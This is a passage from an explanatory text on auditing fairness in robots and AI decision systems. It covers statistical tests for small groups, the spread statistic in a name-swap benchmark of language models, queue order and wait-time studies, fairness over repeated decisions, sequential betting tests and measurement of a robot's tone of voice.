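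In *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) criticise the common practice of applying the same cut-off, such as a gap of 20 percentage points, to groups of 10 and groups of 10,000. They use a conventional test for large groups. For small ones, they simulate many pairs of underlying rates that fit the observed counts, and report a disparity only if the middle 95% of the resulting differences excludes zero. They also calculate how badly a small group must be treated before the disparity is detectable. If a robot ignored 30% of all requests, it would have to ignore at least six people in a group of ten. That minimum rises to eight if the robot ignored 40% of all requests, and to nine if it ignored 50%. If it ignored 90%, a disparity would be undetectable even in a group of 34 people who were all ignored.

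The data can't support a conclusion about a group that falls below these limits, but that group may still be getting the worst service in the shop. With ordinary recordings, investigators can only wait for more visits. In an audit, they can choose a few intersections in advance and recruit enough testers from each. Testing all 24 groups would still require a correction for multiple comparisons, since at least one false alarm would be likely even with equal treatment.

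Many reports instead summarise all groups in one number, such as the gap between the best-treated and the worst-treated group. In *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) show that such summaries exaggerate disparities because random error pushes the groups apart. For the variance between groups, the average exaggeration has a simple form:

observed variance = true variance + average squared standard error

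If the robot treats ten groups identically and each group's average distance has a standard error of 5 cm, the observed variance of the averages will be around 25 cm² instead of zero, and the highest and lowest averages will typically be about 15 cm apart. Smaller groups have larger standard errors, so dividing the same customers into more groups makes the robot look less fair.

Subtracting the average squared standard error corrects the variance estimate, but not an interval made by resampling the data, because resampling adds its own noise. In one of Lum and colleagues' simulations, a model was equally accurate for 100 groups of 50 people. Across 1,000 repetitions, neither the uncorrected 95% intervals nor those corrected once ever contained the true variance of zero. After a second correction for the resampling noise, 99.7% of the intervals contained it. On real census data, the uncorrected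 intervals suggested that a model identified high earners more reliably in some racial and age groups than in others, while the double-corrected intervals included zero.

### AgentFairBench and the spread across six groups

Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) made a related mistake in a draft of *AgentFairBench* and then calculated the mistake's exact size. Their benchmark asks language models to make decisions about invented people in three areas. In hiring, a model decides whether to interview an applicant and gives a score from 0 to 100. In lending, it approves or rejects a loan and chooses one of five interest-rate levels. In medical triage, it decides whether to escalate a case and assigns one of five urgency levels.

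The benchmark has 48 public profiles, which contain no age, pronoun or location. Each profile has a matched set of six versions that differ only in the name, which suggests a White, Black or Hispanic man or woman. Depending on the instruction, the models had to decide directly, reason first, simulate a debate between an advocate and a sceptic, or say whether they wanted more information. A control instruction was as long as the request to reason but did not include that request. The models were Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Fable, and Llama 3.1 8B, a small model with public weights. They made 7,909 decisions in June and August 2026, each in a separate call, and most decisions were repeated two or three times with identical input.

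The draft had calculated the spread in each matched set, meaning the highest of the six scores minus the lowest, and compared it with the difference between two identical calls. The spread was about 2.4 times as large, and the draft presented this as substantial disparity. But six random numbers spread out more than two. If F(x) is the probability that one score is at or below x, the average spread of k scores is:

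E[Rₖ] = ∫ [1 − F(x)ᵏ − (1 − F(x))ᵏ] dx

F(x)ᵏ is the probability that all k scores are at or below x, and (1 − F(x))ᵏ is the probability that all are above it. The bracket is therefore the probability that x lies between the lowest score and the highest, and adding this up over every x gives the average length of the stretch between them. Another score can widen that stretch but never shorten it. For scores that follow a bell curve, the results are:

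| Scores compared | Average spread, in standard deviations | Ratio to the spread of two |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1.69 | 1.50 |
| 4 | 2.06 | 1.82 |
| 6 | 2.53 | 2.25 |
| 10 | 3.08 | 2.73 |

So a perfectly fair model would produce a ratio of about 2.25, which accounts for nearly all of the draft's 2.4. The exact ratio depends on the distribution. For yes-or-no decisions across six groups, it is 1.94 if half of the answers are yes and 2.60 if one in ten is.

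The same arithmetic applies to measurements in metres and seconds. Suppose a robot ignores group membership and its delay is normally distributed across runs, with a standard deviation of 2 seconds. The delays in two runs under identical conditions will differ by 2.3 seconds on average. With one run for each of six groups, the longest and shortest delays will differ by 5.1 seconds on average.

To correct the comparison, Morla and colleagues measured how much each model's answers varied between identical calls, then used that variation to simulate the spread of six scores with no group effect. For a fair model, the ratio of the real spread to the simulated spread should be about 1. The ratio was above 1 in 32 of 40 combinations of model, area and instruction under the old comparison, and in ten under the new one. The main analysis covers 34 combinations, of which 23 had usable noise estimates.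 Their median ratio was 0.88, and only two had a 95% interval entirely above 1. Eleven had an interval entirely below 1, which suggests that their noise estimates were too high, because unequal treatment cannot explain such low ratios. The spread statistic may therefore have missed small disparities in those cases.

In a second test, Morla and colleagues checked whether the six names in a matched set were exchangeable, meaning that swapping them made no systematic difference. They reshuffled the names within each set. Reshuffling leaves a set's highest and lowest scores unchanged, so a test based on the spread within sets would always return a p value of 1. They instead averaged each group's scores over all the sets and used the gap between the highest and lowest group averages.

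The two methods identified different combinations. The two combinations with a clearly large spread both came from Llama, and neither showed a consistent order among the groups (p = .67 and 1.00 after correction). The exchangeability test found four others, none with an unusually large spread. All four were in hiring and came from Sonnet with two instructions, and Llama and Fable with one each.

| Combination | Ratio of spread to noise | p value of exchangeability test |
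|---|---|---|
| Llama, hiring, reason first | 1.89 | .667 |
| Llama, lending, may ask for information | 2.40 | 1.000 |
| Sonnet, hiring, decide directly | 0.97 | .003 |
| Llama, hiring, decide directly | 0.79 | .005 |
| Fable, hiring, simulated debate | 0.99 | .011 |
| Sonnet, hiring, simulated debate | 0.90 | .042 |

These results are compatible. If a different group comes last in every set, the spread can be wide while the group averages stay close together. A small but consistent disparity separates the averages but barely widens the spread. For example, if a robot's stopping distances have a standard deviation of 10 cm and it stops 5 cm closer to one group out of six, the average spread rises only from about 25.3 to 25.9 cm. But over 24 matched sets, that group's average would be 2.2 standard errors below the average of the others. The exchangeability test is therefore the better main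 test for a steady disparity, and the spread is a useful sign of erratic treatment.

In all four combinations that were significant under the exchangeability test, names suggesting White men had the lowest average score, 1.4 to 2.7 points below the highest group on the 100-point scale. This is the opposite of what such audits usually test for, and the evidence for it is weak. Morla and colleagues collected the hiring profiles in two halves and report a p value of .028 (1/6 × 1/6) for White men coming last in both. That calculation assumes that White men were chosen in advance. If they were chosen because they came last in the first half, the probability that they would also come last in the second by chance is 1/6, or .17. The number of significant combinations also depends on the correction for multiple tests. It is four with the method that Morla and colleagues used, six under the original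 wording of their plan, and three with a stricter version that allows for any relationship between the tests.

The benchmark uses only five names per group, so it cannot separate the effect of a group from the effect of particular names, and names also suggest social class. Its hiring test had a 98% chance of detecting a penalty of 0.8 standard deviations for one group, but only a 66% chance of detecting a penalty of 0.5. The benchmark tests only written decisions, so its scores don't measure how a robot running the same model would approach, wait for or look at people.

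The correction applies to robots more readily than the scores do. Investigators who compare stopping distances across six groups should compare the spread with that of six repeated runs in front of the same mannequin, not two. They should also report the spread across groups in centimetres, because its ratio to the spread across repeated runs becomes meaningless when an agent hardly varies. When Llama had the option to ask for more information, it gave nearly identical answers each time it received the same hiring profile, so a spread across groups of only 1.2 points out of 100 produced a ratio of 17. A robot that always stops within a millimetre of the same spot could produce a similar ratio from a gap of half a centimetre between groups.

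## Order of service and disparities that build up over time

The pharmacy robot also chooses whom to serve first. If two customers come in together and the robot turns to one of them, the other has to wait, even if the robot later approaches her at the same speed and stops at the same distance. Someone has to go second, so a single wait does not show a disparity. There is a disparity if one group goes second more often, and the extra waiting adds up over repeated visits.

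### Who goes first

An overtaking happens when the robot serves a later arrival before somebody who was already waiting. If customer i arrived at time aᵢ and the robot began to serve her at time bᵢ, customer j overtook her if:

aᵢ < aⱼ and bⱼ < bᵢ

To compare groups, investigators take every pair of customers from different groups whose waits overlapped and check whether the robot served the later arrival first. Suppose a customer in a headscarf arrived first in 200 of these pairs and was overtaken in 24, while a bare-headed customer arrived first in another 200 and was overtaken in 10. The rates are 12% and 5%. Customers in headscarves account for 24 of the 34 overtakings, or 71%, whereas under equal treatment they would account for about half.

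Serving a later arrival first is sometimes justified, for instance when that customer's order is ready and the earlier customer's is not. Investigators should list such reasons in advance. They should also take arrival times from an independent camera. A robot that is slow to detect people in headscarves will log them as arriving second, and its records will not show that others were served ahead of them.

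Simultaneous arrivals are a cleaner test, because neither customer has a prior claim. Suppose the robot picks the bare-headed customer first in 55% of such pairs, and each service takes three minutes, or 180 seconds. The extra wait for each customer is the chance of going second times the length of a service:

Headscarf: 0.55 × 180 = 99 seconds

No headscarf: 0.45 × 180 = 81 seconds

If two customers arrive together and a robot serves the one without a headscarf first 55% of the time, with the other waiting three more minutes, customers in headscarves wait 18 seconds longer on average. On any one visit, though, the extra wait is either nothing or three minutes. An audit would need about 780 independent pairs of customers for an 80% chance of distinguishing the 55% rate from an even split. Ordinary customers seldom arrive at the same moment, so investigators would have to send in testers two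 at a time.

*The differential treatment of women during service recovery* (Cummings and Seitchik, 2020) describes a 1984 study by Zinkhan and Stoiadin of whom human salespeople served first. A man and a woman approached a salesperson simultaneously in shops with high, moderate or low prices. In 162 observations, the man was served first 63% of the time and the woman 23.5%, and the rest were counted as equal service. If each service took three minutes, the woman would wait an average of 71 seconds longer than the man. The gap is too large to be due to chance, but the study is four decades old and is weak evidence of how salespeople behave now.

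If all services take equally long, changing their order redistributes the waiting without changing the total. In the example, the two waits add up to 180 seconds whoever goes first. When the disfavoured group is small, its members can therefore wait much longer while everyone else saves too little time to notice. If 10% of customers each wait a minute longer than they would in a fair queue, the other 90% each save less than seven seconds.

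### Customers who leave before their turn

Some customers give up and go home. Like unanswered requests, these visits have no completed wait, and leaving them out can reverse the result. Suppose 100 customers from each group ask for help:

| | Headscarf | No headscarf |
|---|---|---|
| Robot serves them after 2 minutes | 40 | 50 |
| They leave after 4 minutes | 30 | 0 |
| Robot serves them after 6 minutes | 30 | 50 |
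| Average wait for completed services | 3.7 min | 4.0 min |
| Average wait from the survival curve | 4.4 min | 4.0 min |

Going by completed services alone, customers in headscarves seem to get faster service. A survival curve corrects this by using each person's wait for as long as it lasted. It plots S(t), the estimated share of people who would still be waiting after t minutes if nobody left. At each moment when the robot serves someone, the analyst multiplies the curve by:

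1 − (number of people the robot serves at that moment / number still waiting just before)

For customers in headscarves, the curve drops to 1 − 40/100 = 0.6 at two minutes. It stays at 0.6 when 30 people leave, then drops to zero at six minutes, when the robot serves the remaining 30. The average wait is the area under the curve, 2 × 1 + 4 × 0.6 = 4.4 minutes.

This calculation assumes that the people who left would have waited as long as those who stayed. If they left because they saw the robot ignoring them, 4.4 minutes is too low. Investigators should therefore also report the share of each group that the robot served, here 70% and 100%, because this measure doesn't depend on that assumption.

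### Waits in coffee shops and at polling places

Field studies of people, such as the crosswalk audit in Portland, have found differences in waiting time. *Ladies first* (Myers, Bellows and colleagues, 2010) timed orders in Boston-area coffee shops and found that women waited 20 seconds longer than men on average, even after adjustment for what they ordered. The data covered 295 transactions in eight shops, according to The Harvard Crimson (2007), and the analysis also adjusted for the customer's appearance and the length of the queue. Race, age and appearance had no effect on the wait.

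The researchers did not assign customers or orders at random, so the gap might reflect requests by women that went unrecorded. Myers and colleagues report two patterns that count against this explanation: the gap was smaller where more of the staff were women, and larger when the shop was busy. They conclude that staff hostility or assumptions about female customers caused at least part of the gap. That is a stronger conclusion than Myers drew in public when the results first appeared. The Middlebury Campus (2007) reported that much of the press had wrongly assumed the team was claiming definite discrimination, and Myers called it a small study. With only eight shops, a few unusual baristas could have produced both patterns.

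Given the link with crowding, an audit of how robots serve queues has to include busy hours. The stopping-distance audit used quiet periods to reduce variation, but a robot chooses whom to serve first only when more than one person is waiting.

*Racial Disparities in Voting Wait Times* (Chen, Haggag and colleagues, 2019), a much larger study, found a racial gap in waiting times at US polling places that may not involve any overtaking. It used smartphone location records from the day of the 2016 presidential election to find phones that came within 60 metres of a polling place and appeared inside the building. It excluded phones that had also spent time there in the week before or after, since these probably belonged to people who lived or worked nearby. That left 154,489 likely voters at 43,413 polling places.

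A phone reports its position only now and then, so the researchers calculated the shortest and longest possible stay and took the midpoint. For example, suppose a phone was recorded outside the circle at 8:20, inside it from 8:23 to 8:37, and outside again at 8:40. It stayed between 14 and 20 minutes, so the researchers would count 17.

The average stay at a polling place was 19 minutes. Residents of entirely Black neighbourhoods waited about five minutes (29%) longer than residents of entirely White ones, and were 74% more likely to spend over half an hour at the polling place. Within the same county, the gap was 3.3 minutes. Chen and colleagues applied the same method to the days around the election, when nobody was voting, and found no such gap. Their estimates of average waits by state also correlated strongly (0.86) with the waits voters reported in a survey.

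The data describe neighbourhoods rather than individual voters, and the stay includes the time it takes to vote. Some very short stays may belong to people who saw the queue and left, which would make the worst places look faster than they were. The researchers left out stays of more than two hours to exclude poll workers. This may have removed some of the longest waits, but the gap remained when they set the limit anywhere between one and five hours.

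They found no conclusive explanation for the longer waits, though larger gaps at busier polling places suggest that some places had too few resources. In that case, Black voters would wait longer on average even if every polling place served people strictly in order of arrival. A pharmacy chain could produce the same result by giving fewer robots to its branches in some districts. As with stopping distance, only a comparison across branches would reveal this.

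### Equal steps and unequal totals

To add up what happens to a customer, investigators need a model of how one decision leads to the next. The usual one is the Markov decision process, which has five parts:

| Part | In the pharmacy |
|---|---|
| State | Who is waiting, for how long, and what the robot has understood so far |
| Action | Approach a customer, ask her to repeat herself, or fetch an order |
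| Transition probabilities | The chance of each next state, given the present state and the action |
| Reward | What each step gains or costs someone |
| Discount factor γ | How much less a reward counts for each step of delay |

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. If it matters that the robot kept a customer waiting last month, the state has to include her last visit.

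Let uₜ be the customer's benefit at step t. Her return is the sum of γᵗuₜ over all steps, where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.9, a benefit ten steps from now counts for only 35% of its value today. Discounting suits a bank that prefers money sooner, but in an audit it would understate later harm. Investigators can set γ to 1 and add up the benefits over a fixed period, such as a year.

Three standards of fairness follow. Parity at each step requires the same average benefit for both groups at every t:

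E[uₜ | G = 1] = E[uₜ | G = 0]

Parity of returns requires only that the totals match:

E[Σγᵗuₜ | G = 1] = E[Σγᵗuₜ | G = 0]

Fairness given the history compares people with the same record of past service, H:

E[uₜ | G = 1, H = h] = E[uₜ | G = 0, H = h]

Suppose a pair of customers, one from group A and one from group B, arrives ten times. The robot serves the customer from group A first on the first five occasions and the customer from group B first on the last five. The two groups' returns are equal if γ is 1, but their rewards differ at every step. Under the history standard, the robot may let a customer go first because she went second last time, as long as it does so for both groups.

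Parity at each step guarantees parity of returns if both groups go through the same number of steps, but not if the number of steps depends on the outcomes of earlier ones. Suppose a robot understands 90% of requests from most customers but only 75% from customers with a foreign accent. After each failure, it asks the customer to repeat the request, and it is equally polite to both groups. Every attempt takes ten seconds, so both groups spend the same time on each step. But if attempts succeed or fail independently, customers with a foreign accent need an average of 1 / 0.75 = 1.33 attempts, 20% more than the 1 / 0.9 = 1.11 that most customers need.

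That is only about two seconds per request, but the failures are not spread evenly. If customers give up after two failed attempts, 6.25% of visits by customers with an accent end without service, compared with 1% of other visits. Over 12 monthly visits, 54% of customers with an accent and 11% of other customers leave without service at least once.

### What it takes to equalise returns

Most formal work on fairness over time concerns loans, jobs or recommendations. *Fairness with Dynamics* (Wen, Bastani and Topcu, 2019) separates the decision-maker's reward from the reward of the person affected by the decision. A pharmacy robot that completes the most orders per hour may do so by skipping customers who are slow to serve. Fairness therefore has to be judged by the customers' returns, while the pharmacy's return measures how much the pharmacy gives up to be fair.

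They simulated a bank that repeatedly decides whether to lend to the same people. A repaid loan improves an applicant's record, and a refusal can damage it, because the applicant may turn to more expensive credit. The bank's reward is its profit, less a penalty for risk, and an applicant's benefit is simply getting a loan. The gap is the difference in how often White applicants and applicants from minorities get loans, with later steps counting less:

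| Lending rule | Bank's reward | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores race | 10.43 | 0.42 |
| Limits the gap as if lending never changed anyone's record | 10.41 | 0.14 |
| Limits the gap and takes later effects into account | 10.40 | 0.10 |
| Gives everyone the same chance, whatever their record | 10.00 | 0 |

The rule that treated identical records identically had by far the largest gap. Reducing that gap to 0.10, the limit Wen and colleagues had set, lowered the bank's reward by only 0.3%. However, the improvement over the rule that ignored later effects was modest, and the researchers chose several parameters by hand, including how much a refusal harms an applicant. The simulation therefore shows that later effects can matter but doesn't estimate how much.

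Wen and colleagues also prove that a fair rule always exists if the benefit of an action doesn't depend on a person's state, as with a loan that everybody wants. Physical behaviour seldom meets this condition. A stopping distance of 150 cm helps a wheelchair user to turn but only delays an adult on foot. To apply their method to the pharmacy robot, engineers would need a measure of benefit for each customer in each situation, and data on how their behaviour changes after good and bad service. The result that the best fair rule may have to choose at random carries over easily. When two customers arrive together, tossing a coin gives both the same expected wait.

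Chi, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Return Parity in Markov Decision Processes*, ask when groups can receive equal returns and what makes their returns differ. Sometimes no policy can make the returns equal. In their example, one group starts in a good state and the other in a bad one, and no action moves anybody between the two. Similarly, if a robot has no touchscreen and never understands a particular customer's speech, choosing better actions won't help her, but adding a touchscreen would.

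When the groups do differ in their returns, Chi and colleagues prove that the gap is no larger than:

1 / (1 − γ) × (reward difference + R × policy difference + state difference)

R is the largest possible reward at one step. The reward difference arises when the same action in the same state benefits the groups differently, as with the wheelchair user's turning room. The policy difference arises when the robot treats the groups differently in the same state, for instance by choosing the bare-headed customer to break a tie. The state difference arises when one group ends up in bad states more often, as customers with an accent do when the robot fails to understand them. An audit that compares only the robot's responses to identical situations would detect the policy difference but miss the state difference.

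The formula gives an upper limit on the gap but does not show how much each source contributes to it. With γ = 0.95, the first factor is 20, so the limit may be far above the real gap. The formula is therefore more useful for identifying possible sources of the gap than for measuring it.

To reduce disparities, Chi and colleagues trained a recommendation system to make the situations of two groups more alike, either men and women or younger and older users. They simulated users from real ratings of films and books, gave each user 32 recommendations, and counted the ratings as rewards. Stronger alignment narrowed the gap between the groups but also lowered overall satisfaction. Because making the better-off group worse off can equalise returns, an audit should report each group's return as well as the gap. A similar test for a robot would have to replace ratings with minutes, completed requests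 and comfort, and its simulated customers would have to react to the robot's movements.

### Which period counts

The result also depends on the period over which investigators add up. A robot that favours one group until June and the other from July looks fair over the year, although everyone had six bad months. Cimpean, Orzan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness-Aware Reinforcement Learning (FAReL)*, build the period into their framework. It keeps a history of every situation, action, reward and piece of feedback, and calculates fairness over any chosen stretch of it. For two groups g and h, one of its measures is:

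−|Pr(favourable decision | g) − Pr(favourable decision | h)|

Zero means perfect fairness, and lower values are worse. The learning program treats fairness as a goal alongside performance and produces several policies that balance the two differently, so people can choose among them.

Cimpean and colleagues simulated job hiring and credit-card fraud detection, measuring fairness in who was hired and whose transactions the system flagged. The policies became fairer with only a minor loss in performance. Fairness between groups did not guarantee fairness between individuals, or the reverse. In the pharmacy, for example, the robot could always serve one regular customer in a headscarf first and another last, and the average wait for customers in headscarves would look normal.

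The framework would need two changes to assess a robot's movements. Its measures for hiring and fraud count yes-or-no decisions, so investigators would have to replace the probabilities with average seconds or centimetres and keep the sign. The robot would also have to recognise returning customers to build a history of each individual. It could use prescription numbers at the counter, but at the door it would probably need face recognition, which many customers would dislike more than waiting.

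Other work measures whether people end up better or worse off than they started. *A Causal Lens for Learning Long-term Fair Policies* (Lear and Zhang, 2025) models repeated yes-or-no decisions about people whose qualifications change, and compares the groups' total gains. It divides the difference into a direct effect of the decisions, a delayed effect through people's later circumstances, and a part that would exist under any policy. If the robot cuts a customer short, her unanswered question is a direct effect, and any resulting drop in the number of questions she asks next month is a delayed one. Separating these effects in a real shop would require a causal model of how customers change, which the robot's log does not provide.

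*Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections* (Jabbari and Wang, 2026) studies what such fairness costs. In its model, a lender selects people according to a score, which rises if they succeed and falls if they fail. Fairness means keeping the average scores of two groups close together. In a single round, this can cost the lender nearly all its profit, even if the groups start out almost identical. Over many rounds, the cost can be low if the lender invests in people who lose it money now but whose scores tend to improve. Jabbari and Wang support this with proofs and simulations on artificial and real credit scores.

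A robot might similarly spend 30 seconds learning a customer's accent. If that raised its success rate with her from 75% to 90%, it would save about 2.2 seconds per request and make up the 30 seconds after 14 requests. The argument depends on the robot improving, so engineers would have to measure its success rate before and after.

### People who disappear from the data

Customers who get poor service may stop coming, and the recordings then improve although the robot hasn't. Suppose the 75% success rate for customers with an accent is an average of two equal halves. The robot understands 90% of requests from one half and 60% from the other. Each customer makes one request a month, and 98% return after a success but only 80% after a failure. Of 1,000 customers with an accent, the numbers change as follows:

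| | At the start | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Customers it understands 90% of the time | 500 | 314 |
| Customers it understands 60% of the time | 500 | 157 |
| Average success rate | 75% | 80% |

The robot has driven away more than two-thirds of the customers it served worst, even though the gap between them and the rest seems to have narrowed from 15 to 10 percentage points. If engineers retrain it on recent recordings, it will have fewer examples of these customers' speech to learn from. Chi and colleagues cite a similar result by Hashimoto and colleagues (2018), who showed that training a system to minimise its average error can shrink an underrepresented group further when its members tend to leave.

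The same problem arises within a single day if the robot serves only some of the people who need help. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) examines decisions whose correctness can be checked only for the people accepted, as when a bank learns who repays only by lending. It proves that equality among accepted people does not imply equality overall. One common measure, the share of qualified people who are accepted, becomes useless because it is always 100% among accepted people. Likewise, if the pharmacy looks only at customers the robot helped, it will find that everyone who needed help got it.

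A model can guess the missing information, but its errors may create or hide a gap. Let r be the share of a group that the robot passes over, and e the average error in the guesses about those people. If investigators compare how many people in each group need help, Valdrighi and colleagues show that:

observed gap = true gap + (r₁e₁ − r₀e₀)

Suppose half of the customers with an accent and half of those without one need help, so the true gap is zero. The robot passes over 40% of the first group and 10% of the second. Among the customers passed over, the model underestimates the share who need help by 30 percentage points for the first group and 10 for the second. The observed gap is then 0.4 × (−0.3) − 0.1 × (−0.1) = −0.11, so customers with an accent seem to need help less often.

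Valdrighi and colleagues' learning method limits both the observed gap and the estimated error, and makes the system more likely to accept some people it would otherwise reject. In partly artificial simulations, it was almost as fair as a system that had all the missing information. A robot could do the equivalent by occasionally offering help to randomly chosen people it would normally ignore, and recording whether they wanted it.

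Investigators can also follow everyone who visited in a given month and count each failure to return as an outcome. Some people will have moved house or recovered, so the rate at which each group fails to return matters more than any single absence. Testers are also useful because they keep coming back however badly the robot treats them.

### Watching a robot in use

A robot that passes an audit in January may behave differently after a software update in March, so the pharmacy would like to keep checking. Fixed-sample audit tests assume that investigators analyse the data once. If they run a new test at the 5% level every month on that month's visits, and the robot treats everyone equally, the chance of at least one false alarm within a year is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. Testing all the data so far each month reduces this to about 20%, because successive tests share most of their data, but the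 chance keeps rising as long as the testing continues.

Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, offer a test that investigators can check after every customer. An imaginary gambler starts with one unit of money and bets that the groups will differ. Each time one new measurement from each group is available, her money changes by this rule:

new money = old money × [1 + λ × (Y₁ − Y₀)]

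Y₁ and Y₀ are the two measurements on a scale from 0 to 1. The stake λ lies between −1 and 1, and its sign is the direction of the bet. She must choose λ before seeing the pair. At the 5% level, the test rejects equal treatment when her money reaches 20.

For the pharmacy, investigators could divide each delay by 60 seconds and count longer delays and ignored requests as 1. With a constant stake of 0.5 on longer delays for customers in headscarves, five pairs might go like this:

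| Pair | Headscarf | No headscarf | Y₁ − Y₀ | Multiplier | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 s | 12 s | +0.20 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 18 s | 30 s | −0.20 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 42 s | 12 s | +0.50 | 1.25 | 1.24 |
| 4 | 30 s | 18 s | +0.20 | 1.10 | 1.36 |
| 5 | 12 s | 24 s | −0.20 | 0.90 | 1.23 |

The gambler is slightly ahead, which is very weak evidence. If customers in headscarves wait six seconds longer on average and the differences have a standard deviation of 18 seconds, the gambler will need about 80 pairs to reach 20. A test with a fixed sample size would need about 71 pairs for 80% power, but the data could be tested only once.

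The threshold of 20 keeps the risk of a false alarm to at most 5%, however long the monitoring lasts. If the robot treats both groups equally, the multiplier averages 1, so the bet is fair and no stopping rule can raise her expected money above 1. If she plans to stop as soon as she has 20, her chance of getting there can't be more than 1 in 20, because her expected money would then be more than 1.

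A constant stake is easy to follow but inefficient, because the gambler usually loses money during a long fair period. After 400 pairs with equal treatment, she would typically have about 0.01 left. If an update then introduced the six-second gap, she would need about 200 pairs to detect it instead of 80. Chugg and colleagues adjust the size and direction of the stake after each pair, using only earlier results, so the gambler bets little while the groups look alike.

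They compared this betting method with repeated permutation tests on data about credit, income and health insurance. Repeating the test at an unchanged 5% level sometimes gave an answer sooner, but only with false alarm rates above 50%. Halving the level after every test limits false alarms when nothing else changes, but by the twelfth test the level is about 0.001%, and real gaps take longer to detect. The betting method nearly always detected real gaps fastest for a given false alarm rate. It also kept its guarantee when the researchers replaced a fair model with an unfair one partway through.

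The guarantee requires that, if treatment is equal, both sides of the next pair have the same expected value given everything seen so far. Ordinary customers may not meet this condition. It fails if the same people keep coming back. Suppose the robot is slow with one woman because of her quiet voice, and she visits every Monday. The gambler can learn to bet on Mondays and win, even though headscarves have no effect on the robot's speed. The condition also fails if one group comes at busier hours. Investigators can reduce both problems by using each customer once and pairing visits from the same hour, or avoid them by sending in new testers and choosing at random who wears the headscarf.

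The method can also ignore gaps below a margin. The gambler divides her money between two games, one for each direction, and subtracts the margin from the difference each time. The test rejects when the money in either game reaches 40 times its starting amount. But gaps just above the margin take many pairs to detect. With a margin of five seconds, confirming the six-second gap would take about 2,400 pairs instead of 80, even with the best constant stake.

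Unlike a betting test, which gives an alarm, a runtime fairness monitor continually assesses a system. Lear and Zhang describe one by Henzinger and colleagues (2023) that updates its assessment with every event. For the pharmacy, a running estimate of the gap in seconds would be more useful than an alarm for finding when a problem began and whether a repair worked. Its margin of error must also allow for constant checking. The two tools work well together, since the pharmacy can use the betting test to decide when to investigate and the estimate to see how large the gap is.

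Fairness shields change a system's decisions. The shields in *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) keep the difference between groups within a limit by the end of a fixed period, while overruling the system as little as possible. The tests used standard data sets of decisions about people, such as credit applicants, and involved no physical movement.

A shield could control the order of service more easily than a robot's manner, because order is a series of clear choices. Suppose that on 20 occasions a bare-headed customer arrives at the same time as one in a headscarf, and the shield must ensure that each group goes first at least nine times. If the robot serves the bare-headed customer first in 11 of the first 13 ties, the shield must put the customer in the headscarf first in all of the last seven. This meets the requirement, but seven bare-headed customers have gone second because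 of their group, which may itself be direct discrimination. Tossing a coin at every tie from the start would avoid choosing by group, but it could not guarantee the required minimum.

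## Tone of voice, turn-taking and gaze

The pharmacy robot can serve two customers in a fair order, from the same distance and with the same words, and still sound colder to one of them, interrupt her or look past her. Position data and transcripts don't show these differences, so investigators need separate measures for the sound of the robot's voice, the timing of its replies and the direction of its gaze.

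### Separating the voice from the words

Prosody is the pitch, loudness, rate and rhythm of speech. Researchers can measure it by having listeners rate recordings for warmth or respect. Polite words can make a flat voice seem friendlier, so researchers first make the words unintelligible. A low-pass filter does this by removing the high frequencies that distinguish most consonants. With a cut-off of around 400 Hz, the recording sounds like someone talking behind a wall, with the melody and rhythm still audible. The listeners should not know whom the speaker was addressing. Several listeners should rate each clip, and the analysis has to account for the fact that ratings by the same listener tend to be similar, for instance with a mixed model.

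The other way is to calculate prosody from the sound wave:

| Measure | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Pitch | Repetitions of the sound wave per second (Hz), averaged over the voiced parts |
| Pitch variation | Standard deviation of pitch within a reply, in semitones |
| Loudness | 20 × log₁₀(average amplitude / reference amplitude), in decibels |
| Rate | Words or syllables divided by the length of the reply |
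| Pauses | Number and total length of silences within a reply |

Semitones are a suitable unit for differences in pitch because listeners hear the ratio between frequencies. The distance in semitones between frequencies f₁ and f₂ is 12 × log₂(f₁ / f₂), so a rise from 100 to 110 Hz is 1.7 semitones but a rise from 200 to 210 Hz is only 0.8. Measured loudness depends on where the microphone is. In an open space, a robot speaking at the same volume sounds about 0.7 decibels quieter from 108 cm away than from 100 cm. A microphone on the robot records how loudly it speaks, and a second one beside the customer records how loud the speech is when it reaches her.

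*Reference-Based Prosody and Rhythm Evaluation for Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2026) gives typical values from 3,863 hours of conversation, which investigators can use to judge the size of a difference. The typical speech rate is about 176 words a minute, with a usual range of 156 to 196. If the robot spoke 10 words a minute more slowly to one group, the gap would be a quarter of the width of that range. Investigators also need listeners' ratings to find out whether slower speech comes across as patient or condescending.

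### How police officers spoke to drivers

In *The Thin Blue Waveform* (2021), Camp and colleagues used the listening method on police body camera recordings. According to the University of Michigan, where Camp works, the study used 250 clips from stops of male drivers, half of them Black and half White, and 414 listeners of various races and genders. The researchers cut out the driver's speech and edited the officer's so that only the tone came through. Listeners rated officers as significantly less friendly and less at ease with Black drivers, whatever the race and gender of the listener or the officer.

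A fuller account, the University of Michigan's *Racial disparities in police officers' tone of voice can undermine trust* (2021), covers 450 recordings of more than 100 officers across three analyses. Each recording has nearly 12 seconds of the officer's speech. In these recordings, officers also sounded less respectful to Black drivers. Neither account gives the size of the gap.

In a follow-up, nearly 250 customers at a driving licence office each listened to 20 clips. Half heard officers talking to Black men, and the rest heard officers talking to White men. Those who heard the stops of Black men said they would trust and support the officers' department less. If the customers were assigned to the two groups at random, the recordings caused the difference in trust.

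The cause of the difference in tone is harder to establish, because nobody assigned drivers to officers at random. If officers who sound colder to every driver make a larger share of the stops of Black men than of White men, a gap will appear even if no officer treats the two groups differently, much as busy hours can produce a gap in the pharmacy's recordings. Comparing each officer's stops of Black and White drivers would remove this problem, but 450 recordings of more than 100 officers leave only about four per officer. The stops may also differ in place, hour and reason.

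The driver's behaviour complicates the measurement, as a customer's does when they step back from a robot. An officer may sound tense because the driver does, and the driver may sound tense because of how the officer began. The officer's first words, before the driver has answered, therefore give the cleanest comparison. An audit of a voice agent can reduce this problem further by randomly assigning testers to call times and giving them all the same script.

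### Whether the agent understands the speaker

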